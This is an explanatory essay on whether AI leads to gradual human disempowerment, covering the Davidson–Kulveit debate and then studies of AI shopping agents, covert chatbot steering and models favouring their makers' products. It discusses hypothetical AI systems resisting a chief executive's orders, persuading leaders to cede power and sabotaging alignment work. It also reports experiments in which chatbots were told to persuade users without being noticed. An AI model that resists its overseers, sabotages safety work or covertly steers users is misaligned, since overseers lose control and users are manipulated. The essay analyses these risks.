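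Using one of these systems to protect people from the others could make people more dependent on that system. Davidson suggests, for example, that governments could tax AI and share out the money. Kulveit objects that people would then depend much more heavily on a government that no longer depends on them. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asked why this would be worse than today, when all property already relies on the state to protect it. A participant who answered for Kulveit replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Very rich owners, too, rely entirely on others continuing to respect their property if nobody needs their work.

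### Competition and how far the loss could go

Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A company that insists on checking its AI's decisions moves more slowly than a rival that doesn't. If the two start out equal, and the careful company grows by 5% a year while the rival grows by 10%, the rival is twice as large after 15 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist this pressure to lose their positions to people who give in to it. Expectations can speed up the shift to AI. When students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skills it requires, and the resulting shortage of skilled people is another reason to use AI.

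The argument depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which the paper does not estimate. If checking reduced the careful company's growth from 10% to 9.9%, the rival would be only about 1% larger after 15 years, and most companies could be careful without falling far behind. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, this argument and others like it also depend on the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption.

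Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, but AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. Suppose people direct all of an economy that produces 100 units a year. Later it produces 10,000 units, of which people direct 500. They are five times as rich, but their share has fallen from 100% to 5%, so the loss is relative. Now suppose AI-run businesses have also bid up the price of land and energy, so that people's food, housing and heating cost 800 units instead of 40. People can no longer afford them, so the loss is absolute.

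These terms compare humans with AI systems and don't specify how the human share is divided among people. The 500 units could belong to eight billion people or to twenty. Relative disempowerment can therefore occur alongside concentration of control, and it becomes human disempowerment only when nobody's share is large enough to change much.

David Duvenaud, a co-author and University of Toronto computer scientist, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that the early stages would probably look very good for the average person. Goods and services would become cheaper and better, perhaps for a long time. He expects the danger to come later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, power or some other basic resource runs short. People would then be using resources that AI systems could put to other uses, and a government might see that as wasteful. He said he had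 no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would eventually lose even a small income.

### Institutions that no longer need their heads

Davidson expects the few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries to protect their own position. Kulveit replied under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few dozen people do not control large companies and states in the way Davidson supposes, and that someone nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. Kulveit assumes that an institution's AI systems will likewise serve the institution's interests rather than those of the person at the top.

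A chief executive might decide that her company's shopping agent should stop charging fees on purchases. But investors, lenders and staff depend on that revenue, and the board can replace her. She can give the order but may not be able to make it last. If AI systems later do most of the company's work and are instructed to protect its business, they might resist the order for the same reasons the board would.

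AI could make institutions more independent of the people in them. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, points out that companies currently have to think with human brains. Information gets lost between employees, and someone in a dispute with a large company can win by outwitting the person handling the case. With AI, the company could put far more computing power into the case than its opponent, and its AI systems could share all their information with each other. He would bet that it is easier to "upload Google" than to upload a person. Duvenaud adds in an online comment that bureaucracies and corporations have always had to keep some humans healthy and happy enough to run them, which gave those humans bargaining power. The chief executive has this bargaining power too, and she would lose it if the company could run without her.

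Kulveit thinks that if the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country will have become a dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the state to resist. If he is right, safeguards against one person seizing control may also make it harder for any human to stay in control.

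Davidson asked what would make a government's AI so loyal to the state that it pushed aside the officials in charge, and why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

Suppose, as in the committee example, that changing an AI system's goals requires every member of a committee to agree. Each member's vote then matters only if all the others vote yes. With three members, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/4, and with ten members, each has an index of 1/512. Every member might truthfully say that they don't control the system, yet the ten could change it tomorrow if they agreed. Kulveit's point about institutions can therefore explain why each leader has little control. To show that the leaders have lost control as a group, he would also have to show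 that they can't agree, or that the system would ignore them if they did.

To show how the first of these might happen, Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than humans. Some officials want its written principles to put world peace first and others want national interests first, so the AI gets a muddled mixture of both. Factions then compete to edit the principles, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of some power structure. Throughout this story, people still have the technical ability to change the AI's goals.

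### The king's revenue service

Kulveit uses the British monarch as an example of a title that has outlasted its power. The country's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these organisations collected and could spend the money, while the present king has almost no say in either. A bill also needs Royal Assent to become law, but no monarch has withheld it since 1708, according to the Institute for Government. The owners of an AI company could end up in the king's position, with income collected in their names but little influence over how the company earns or uses it.

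In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the related example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. They still missed out on most of the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

In the discussion under Davidson's notes, a critic objected that kings lost their power through violence or the threat of it, rather than by gradual drift. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne. American colonists fought a war over taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up much of their remaining power peacefully, but they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer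 to the traditional fear of a sudden AI takeover. Another participant doubted that medieval kings ever had the power their titles implied, since they depended on their nobles.

The monarchy is good evidence that a title can survive for centuries after the power has gone, but not that the power can disappear without a fight. Neither side of the exchange dwells on the fact that other people gained what the old rulers lost. The king's power went to Parliament and ministers, and the aristocrats' economic lead went to industrialists. These examples therefore fit a transfer of control between humans better than a loss of control by all of them.

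The same critic also noted that many of the best writers were commoners, and that they persuaded some kings and aristocrats to give up power voluntarily. AI systems that produce most of the world's culture might similarly persuade people to hand power to AI. Kulveit thinks leaders are as exposed to this as anyone, since anonymous posters with almost no money already influence what some of the richest people believe. A leader influenced this way would keep effective control in one sense, because he could still change the outcome by giving a different order. But control also requires the ability to set one's own goals, and AI systems would be shaping his.

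Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that people harmed by bad ideas would lose influence to people who chose better ones. The critic was also hopeful, but cited Voltaire, whose views the French court put up with because he was so much wittier than the aristocracy's defenders. The critic thought AI could produce such wit cheaply, so pro-human groups might make equally engaging material with 1% of the funding.

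### Deals that leaders might accept

Leaders could also give up control knowingly. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleases with the leader's domain afterwards. Each such deal puts pressure on other leaders, because even those who plan for the long term must survive competition with rivals who don't.

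Whether a leader would accept depends on how much they value the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the year before, everything after the first century makes up about 5% of the total value, and a deal that improved each of the first hundred years by 6% would be worth taking. If the discount is 1% a year, the later years make up 37%, and the deal would have to improve the first century by about 59%. Davidson expects most people to turn such offers down, because they will know that they may live for a very long time and should become less willing to gamble once an excellent life is guaranteed.

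The same co-author argued that leaders might also fail to protect themselves because there is usually no obviously correct way to share the gains from cooperation, even when everyone would benefit. The prisoner's dilemma in the last section left out this problem because both companies received the same reward for holding back. Suppose instead that an agreement to slow down would create 10 points for two companies to divide. The larger company demands 8 because it has more users, and the smaller one demands 5 because it thinks an equal split is fair. The demands add up to 13, so the companies reach no agreement and get nothing, though almost any division would have been better for both.

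Better advice might solve this problem or make it worse. For Duvenaud, the main empirical question is whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make binding threats first, or the weaker ones might refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. He is unsure which would happen. Davidson is more optimistic because he expects few parties and good tools for reaching agreements.

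Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could increase a leader's effective control over a situation by understanding it better. He compares keeping humans in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. His view fits the definition of control used here, because a leader whose AI makes every decision still has effective control if they could get a different result by asking for it. However, leaders who always follow the AI's advice never find out whether it would obey an instruction that went against that advice.

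### Concentration first, loss of control later

The two views could describe successive stages of one process, in which most people first lose influence to the owners and executives of AI companies, who later lose it to AI systems. Davidson finds the first stage much more convincing than the second. When he tried to construct the strongest case for everyone losing control, he avoided starting with a small elite, because he thought it would be too hard to explain how a few well-advised people who could make deals with one another then lost their power. At worst, he suggests, they could wait out economic or military competition in a bunker or as scanned copies of their brains, and then take charge of whatever their AI delegates had won. This assumes that the delegates would hand it over, which those who expect everyone to lose control doubt.

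*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model that helps show what the second stage would require. In the model, humans and AI stop benefiting each other once the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. One condition for humans to be safe without such care is that the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that humans need. Suppose humans need 10 units, the AI's dependence is worth 6 and it would lose 7 in a conflict. The total of 13 is enough to protect them. If the AI stops needing humans, the total falls to 7 and they are no longer safe.

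The paper also applies the model with the people who control the AI as the stronger party and everyone else as the weaker one. This corresponds to the first stage, in which the owners stop needing other people's work. In the second stage, the AI is the stronger party and the owners are the weaker one. The owners would have two advantages that ordinary people lacked. Their control of chips and data centres would give them leverage over the AI, and an aligned AI would care about what they wanted. The second stage therefore requires the owners to lose their leverage and the AI to be indifferent to them.

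Duvenaud expects something close to this. He told Wiblin that gradual disempowerment will most likely get part of the way before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. Davidson could accept that story, because it depends on misaligned AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts the second stage has to explain why the available ways to correct the situation would fail.

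In a separate online discussion, a critic argued that the owners of capital would remain human, would know what their AI systems were doing and could change how they used them. One of the paper's authors replied that many chief executives already don't understand most of what happens in their companies. An executive who noticed the company doing something harmful to stay competitive could close a department, but would find it much harder to stop rivals from causing the same harm. The critic accepted that executives are often ignorant of the details, but said companies still largely serve their shareholders, who would receive most of the surplus even if AI ran the companies. He asked for a story, even a simplified one, in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose values no human endorsed, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He wanted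 to know how the shareholders lost their purchasing power, and why no politician won an election by promising to stop the damage. The critic had the stronger case on who ends up in control. Competition can produce results that no executive wants, but the author had not explained why shareholders would stop being able to spend their money as they chose.

A slower version of the second stage is possible if leaders gradually come to prefer AI successors. Davidson thinks radical cultural change is less likely if the powerful live much longer, since such change often happens as older generations die. A reply to his notes pointed out that old people's influence usually fades well before they die, as they leave their jobs and lose touch with the people who produce culture. If AI systems did all the work, executives could lose influence in the same way while still in office.

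### What each side means by "aligned"

Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit and colleagues use it for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit says everyone could still lose control if an "aligned" AI is only one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment if an "aligned" AI is one that carries out what humanity would want after knowing more and thinking longer.

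| What the AI does | Could everyone still lose control, according to Kulveit? | According to Davidson? |
|---|---|---|
| What its developer wants and approves | Yes | Much less worrying than AI that seeks power |
| Serves an institution's interests | Yes, including the institution's head | Doubtful, because the head could change its goals |
| Represents one person truthfully | Yes, though it would help that person | Unlikely for people with wealth or high office |
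| Carries out what humanity would want on reflection | No | No |

The first three rows show that a clearer definition would not end the dispute. When Kulveit proposed the developer's approval as the standard, Davidson thanked him for clarifying but still disagreed. Kulveit thinks personal AI representatives are worth having, but that companies and states would have stronger ones and could coordinate them more easily. Davidson thinks wealth, formal authority and truthful advice would be enough to protect people who had all three.

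They also classify some cases differently. The co-author who described the hundred-year deal said it did not involve misalignment, because the leader knowingly chose it. Davidson said it did, since a leader with an aligned AI could have handed over to a successor that represented the leader's interests. The co-author then explained that he mainly worried that companies might know how to build an aligned AI but find that it performed much worse than an unsafe one, and that competition would keep them from using it.

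Davidson argues against expecting a long period in which AI is only partly aligned. Companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people do. If those systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they were not, they might be sabotaging the work, and the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. He acknowledges that alignment might become harder as AI systems take on more complex work, or might always reduce their performance. If the loss in performance is small, leaders can use AI that serves them and have little reason to give up control. If it is large, they may know how to keep control and still lose their companies to rivals who don't try to keep it.

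## The view that users keep control or gain it

Davidson and Kulveit both expect most people to lose influence, and disagree mainly about whether anyone keeps it. Some economists think agents could instead give ordinary buyers more say over what they buy. People often settle for a poor purchase because finding a better one takes too long, and an agent can search for almost nothing. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the economics. One of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has its own shopping agent and blocks other companies' agents, though the authors say the views are theirs alone.

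### Cheaper searching and bargaining

The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets strongly influences how people organise firms. Buyers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its promises. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs, and many of them are in human time.

Suppose shops charge between $500 and $700 for the same washing machine, with every price in that range equally likely, and checking each shop takes time that the woman values at $12. The lowest of *n* prices is on average 500 + 200/(*n* + 1) dollars. Checking a third shop lowers her expected price by about $17, but checking a fourth lowers it by only $10, so she checks three and expects to pay $550. If an agent can check a shop for 10 cents, it is worth checking 44 of them, and the expected price falls to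 about $504. Once most buyers use such agents, a shop that charges $690 will sell very little.

An agent can compare noise tests and warranties as easily as prices, so the woman's wish for a quiet machine can affect the purchase more than it could when she had time for only three shops.

Agents may also bargain better than people, who usually want to finish a negotiation quickly. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can talk to many sellers at once and start very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. Some companies also profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match their usage. An agent that chose the right contract would remove that profit. If agents consistently bought better products, companies would have more reason to make what people want and less reason to spend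 on persuading them.

Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about how much of this benefit buyers would keep. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but those differences largely persisted. Sellers can make prices harder to compare. Easier searching can even raise prices when products differ, because each seller finds the buyers who like its product most. Agents can also interfere with one another. If AI lets everyone apply for every job, employers have to sort through many more applications and may choose worse candidates. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

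In slides for a 2025 workshop, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues also set superintelligence aside. They assume that even with transformative AI, people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them. Their argument therefore doesn't answer Kulveit's concern that people will lose their wages. An agent can help the woman spend her money more closely in line with her wishes, but it can't replace her income.

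### Whose agent it is

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user takes from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the shop or platform supplies, as a bowling alley supplies shoes. A user's own agent can compare Walmart with its rivals and use the same saved preferences everywhere, but a shop may slow it down, withhold data from it or block it. A shop's agent works smoothly and has good information about the stock, but it may favour the shop's products and leave out a cheaper product elsewhere.

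Some platforms are already blocking agents that users bring. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents". Adpulp's *How are you currently factoring for AI shopping assistants* reports that a federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but an appeals court then halted the order. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that either kind of agent could win, and that the choices companies and regulators are making now will be hard to reverse once defaults are set.

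One weakness of the distinction is that few people will build their own agent. If the woman takes Muse to Walmart's website, she is using an agent that is independent of Walmart, but Meta runs it and wants fees from the purchases it completes. Shahidi and colleagues also expect that providers may offer agents free and fund them with advertising, which would give providers a reason to steer users even through agents the users bring themselves.

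Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, instead distinguish agents by provider. They contrast a lawyer, who represents one client, with a matchmaker, who goes between two parties and may serve neither. A "platform agent" is a go-between that serves the company controlling it, while an "agent advocate" acts only for its user. An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see what it did. They count OpenAI among the companies that want to become platforms, so an OpenAI agent could count as a platform agent here and as "bring-your-own" in the other scheme.

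Agent advocates could also help users who want the same change act together, by doing some of the coordination. That would give users a kind of control that easier searching alone does not.

Kapoor and colleagues don't expect the market to produce such advocates on its own. They want governments to fund computing power and capable AI models that platforms don't own, and regulators to stop platforms from blocking advocates. They also want open technical standards, including credentials that identify an agent and clearinghouses that protect users against fraud and collusion between agents. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that a company selling advocates could later change sides for profit, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Kapoor is affiliated with Princeton and with Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes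 with Google's.

### Whether competition law is enough

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued in its 2026 comments to the French regulator's consultation that existing competition law can deal with agents. European authorities already have a test for cases where a dominant company ties a new product to an old one. They must show that the products are distinct, that the company dominates the market for the old product, that customers can't realistically get the old product without the new one, and that the arrangement could exclude rivals. The European Commission used similar reasoning against Google for requiring phone makers to install its search app. Italy's regulator is investigating Meta for building its assistant into WhatsApp, and ICLE sees no need for a new doctrine to decide the case.

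ICLE also argues that new rules could do harm while the market is changing quickly. ChatGPT had about 86% of chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025, but about 65% in January 2026. Meta's assistant had less than 1%, so ICLE doubted that putting it into WhatsApp would hurt competition much. Meta's Muse rose rapidly later in 2026, which supports ICLE's claim that leadership can change fast but weakens its case for worrying little about Meta.

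ICLE does not disclose its donors. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, found in tax filings that ICLE received $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021. In 2022 it received $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. This funding is a reason to check ICLE's evidence, but its preference for existing law is not unusual. The French regulator also wants to use current rules before writing new ones, according to Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*. However, the regulator counts the Digital Markets Act among those rules, and ICLE is more sceptical of that act.

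Kapoor and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States, which they say has no history of successful major antitrust enforcement against platforms. ICLE can cite recent rulings against Google over search defaults and app-store payments. But the judge in the search case refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, because Google's competitors promote their own AI in the same way. The tying test also applies only to dominant companies, so a smaller provider could steer its own users without failing it.

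### When accurate recommendations leave buyers worse off

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI agent that ranks products by what its user wants. A platform hosts two of three products and takes a commission on their sales, while a third company sells its product elsewhere. Buyers see only the two hosted products unless they use the AI, which gives them access to all three. The AI either shows each buyer the two products that suit them best and lets them choose ("assistance"), or picks the best one for the buyer to approve or refuse ("delegation"). It ranks products using exact information about how much each buyer values quality, without regard to the platform's profit.

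Buyers in the model compare products imperfectly. They give too much weight to whichever differs more in proportion, price or quality. If price stands out, they count only a fraction *δ* of each product's quality, where *δ* is at least 1/2. These invented figures show what can happen when *δ* is 1/2:

| Machine | Worth to the woman | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
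| A, hosted | $1,000 | $400 | $380 |
| B, sold elsewhere | $800 | Not shown | $270 |
| C, hosted | $400 | $110 | $90 |

Without AI, she compares A with C. Price stands out, so she counts only half of each machine's worth and subtracts the price. A scores 500 − 400 = 100 and C scores 200 − 110 = 90, so she buys A. Her true gain is $1,000 − $400 = $600.

The assistant correctly ranks A first and B second. Price stands out again, but now A scores 120 and B scores 130, so she buys B. Her true gain is $530, $70 less than before, even though A is on her screen and has become cheaper. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. It affects only some buyers, and when the platform hosts the best and worst products, as in this example, assistance makes buyers as a group better off. An assistant that predicted her mistake could show her a different pair. But a provider could exploit the same mistake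 by choosing what to display beside a product, without giving a false ranking.

If she delegates, the agent would choose A and she would gain $620, so at these prices she does better by delegating. But sellers change their prices in response. Buyers who undervalue quality force sellers to compete harder on price, and an agent that gives quality its full value removes that pressure.

The model's pricing formulas show how large this effect can be. Suppose the three products have qualities of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, buyers' willingness to pay for each unit of quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and *δ* is 1/2. Delegation then raises the price of the best product by about 9% compared with a platform that hosts the best and worst products without AI. Slightly more than half of all potential buyers were already buying the best product and still do, so the higher price leaves them worse off. Most of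 the others gain from access to the middle product, and buyers' total gain rises by about 7%. If the platform switches to hosting the best two products, its commissions rise by about 29%.

In the model, platforms never earn more from assistance than from delegation in cases where the two can be compared. In one type of outcome, where the middle product sells to both keen and reluctant spenders, assistance earns the platform only a fraction *δ* of what delegation does. A platform may therefore promote delegation because it supports higher prices, whether or not buyers benefit. Even the platform's best AI design can leave both it and buyers worse off than they would be without AI. The model assumes three products and an AI that reads preferences perfectly, and no one has yet checked its results against real purchases.

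### What the view needs

Users gain control from agents if the agents serve them, if they can tell when an agent doesn't, and if they can easily leave. Even when Guo and colleagues assume that the AI ranks products honestly, some buyers lose money, so to serve users an agent must also know what they want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them all.

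Whether users can detect bad service depends on the purchase. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) contrasts booking a flight, where the user can check the result against clear goals, with choosing a gift for a loved one. Even prices can be hard to judge. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees and struck 186 deals in the market that counted. In two parallel trial markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. Across all the markets, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. A split at least that favourable to the stronger model would occur by chance about 17% of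 the time.

The employees' instructions mattered less than the model. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Asking prices did affect what sellers received, so sellers kept some control over the result, but they had little control over how well their agent negotiated. This was a small trial among volunteers at the company that makes the models, and it did not test agents working against their users.

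Kapoor and colleagues expect people to stay with an agent because of what it has learned about them, even when a rival would be more loyal, so users need a way to take that knowledge with them.

Users are protected from steering only if they can both notice it and leave. Suppose steering would earn a provider an extra $20 a year from a user who is worth $100 a year to it. If she has a 50% chance of noticing and would then leave 80% of the time, the provider expects to lose $40, so steering doesn't pay. If her chance of noticing is only 10%, the expected loss is $8 and steering pays. It also pays if she has a 50% chance of noticing but would then leave only 10% of the time, because the expected loss is $5. Independent testers could detect steering for her, but only if the provider treats them like everyone else. A provider that could predict which users check their purchases would earn the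 most by steering only the others.

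## Whose decisions show up in what agents buy

A provider controls what agents buy only if a different decision by its managers would change the purchases. Outsiders can't reverse Meta's decisions to test this, but they can take the provider's role by giving a chatbot different sets of instructions and checking whether people buy different things.

### Steering set up by researchers

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) randomly gave shoppers one of four tools: ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive products. Each of the 265 participants had €15 to spend on clothing at Amazon and kept whatever was left, according to Zac and Gal's article in the online magazine ProMarket. People who used a chatbot spent more than people who searched. Those with the instructed ChatGPT spent the most, on average over €1 more than those who searched,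 but the Amazon ratings of what people bought hardly differed between the groups. Users did not detect the steering, although chatbot users reported less trust than people who searched.

Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, so the instruction doesn't account for all of the increase. Zac and Gal attribute this to chatbots drawing attention to established brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's own search favours best sellers. Only the difference in spending between the instructed ChatGPT and the ordinary one measures the instruction's effect. If people spend more with a chatbot than without one, that alone doesn't show that anybody steered them.

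Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect of an instruction more cleanly. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a free Kindle book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They promoted a random fifth of the catalogue in different ways.

| What participants used | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
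|---|---|---|
| Search, with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed nothing score zero.

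Without promotion, about 20% of participants would have picked a promoted book by chance. A chatbot told to persuade raised this to 61.2%, so the instruction changed roughly 41 choices in every 100. If Salvi and colleagues had promoted a different fifth of the catalogue, most of those choices would presumably have gone to other books, so deciding which books to promote gave them effective control over those choices. This control came from the conversation, since showing promoted books first had little effect. It did not depend on one company's technology, since the five models showed no significant differences. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce it.

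Participants could swap their book for $1, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Readers may be nearly indifferent between two decent novels, in which case the steering did them little harm.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds. One was strictly better than the other, so indifference can't explain the results. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers paid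 to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

These experiments also give an estimate of the chance that a user notices steering, which was made up in the last section's example. In that example, steering earned a provider $20 a year from a user worth $100, who would leave 80% of the time if she noticed. In Salvi's persuasion group, 22.3% of users reported noticing any bias. At that rate, the provider would expect to lose about $18, so steering would be slightly profitable. Telling the chatbot to be subtle reduced the share who noticed to 14.6%, which would lower the expected loss to about $12. But it also halved the number of choices that changed, from 41 in 100 to 21. If the provider's earnings fell in proportion, to about $10, subtle steering would lose money.

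### Advertising in assistants

Researchers wrote all of those instructions, and there is no comparable evidence of a provider secretly telling its shopping agent to persuade. Advertising gives providers a reason to do this. OpenAI announced its trial of ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. It first charged advertisers $60 per thousand views and had cut this to $25 by April, the Autorité de la concurrence reports, and OpenAI also sold clicks for $3 to $5 each. At the April price, a view earns OpenAI 2.5 cents, so a click earns at least as much as 120 views. Charging by the click gives OpenAI a stronger interest in whether users follow an ad.

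OpenAI says that a separate system places the ads and that the ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers. Another provider told the regulator that its ads had no technical means of influencing its answers. The regulator did not reach the same finding about partnerships. That matters because a partnership that shaped the answer would work like Salvi's persuasive chatbot, whereas an ad beside the answer is closer to the placement that had little effect.

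European law requires platforms to make clear which content is advertising and who paid for it. Some companies are testing ads that start a conversation with the advertiser when a user clicks on them. Several firms told the regulator that users might mistake that conversation for the assistant's own recommendation. Even a clear label may protect users less than lawmakers hope, since labels did little to help Salvi's readers.

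In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads so that the aim of helping users would guide its answers. The promise removes one motive for steering users, but it does not rule out commissions on purchases or affect preferences that a model picked up in training. Both companies' choices show that managers decide whether sellers can pay to appear next to an answer, but not how much those decisions have changed what people buy.

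### Whether models favour their makers

A company could also gain if its model recommended the company's own products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking 13 models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation, sold by several large technology companies. A developer who runs the finished program may become a customer of the company whose service the model chose, often without having compared the alternatives.

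Some services are popular with every model, so Catal and colleagues compared each model with three that had no tie to the companies in the test, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. If Google's model chose Google's services 50% of the time and the unaffiliated models chose them 30% of the time, the bias would be 20 percentage points. Six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant bias when they wrote short pieces of code. When the models worked as agents and built a ten-file project, most of the biases grew:

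| Model | Short pieces of code | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

Early choices also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google had an average share of about 90% in later files that had no technical need to match it. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the bias in some and increased it in others. Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent. A model might favour its maker's services without any manager having asked for it, for example because its training data included more of their documentation.

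The results for consumer brands are different. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product categories between September 30 and October 10, 2026. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But the favouritism did not extend beyond assistants. Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of self-promotion.

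In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models rank AI companies' products and compared the rankings with the products' scores on performance tests. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, or one extra place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the largest bias. The average effect is small next to Claude's 92%.

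*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests a possible cause. It reports 72 experiments and concludes that models favour whatever they identify as themselves. This would explain why a Google model might praise Gemini but not Chrome, though it fits the cloud-service results less well. If so, a company could also produce some favouritism by accident, just by including the model's name in its standing instructions.

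### Who lets agents in

Decisions about access are much easier to trace, because companies announce them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on September 20 that Amazon had blocked Muse from its store, citing security, privacy and transparency. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its agent from the site and Meta had refused. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

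Amazon also has a commercial reason. As Goswami (2026) points out in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Amazon wants to keep the attention of human shoppers, which it can sell to advertisers and use to suggest extra purchases. A shopper whose agent goes straight to the right washing machine sees no ads. Shopify, which supplies the software behind many smaller online stores, welcomed Muse.

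Other retailers give agents partial access. QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, the owner of Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. So Google influences which product the shopper finds, and Walmart influences what else goes into the basket.

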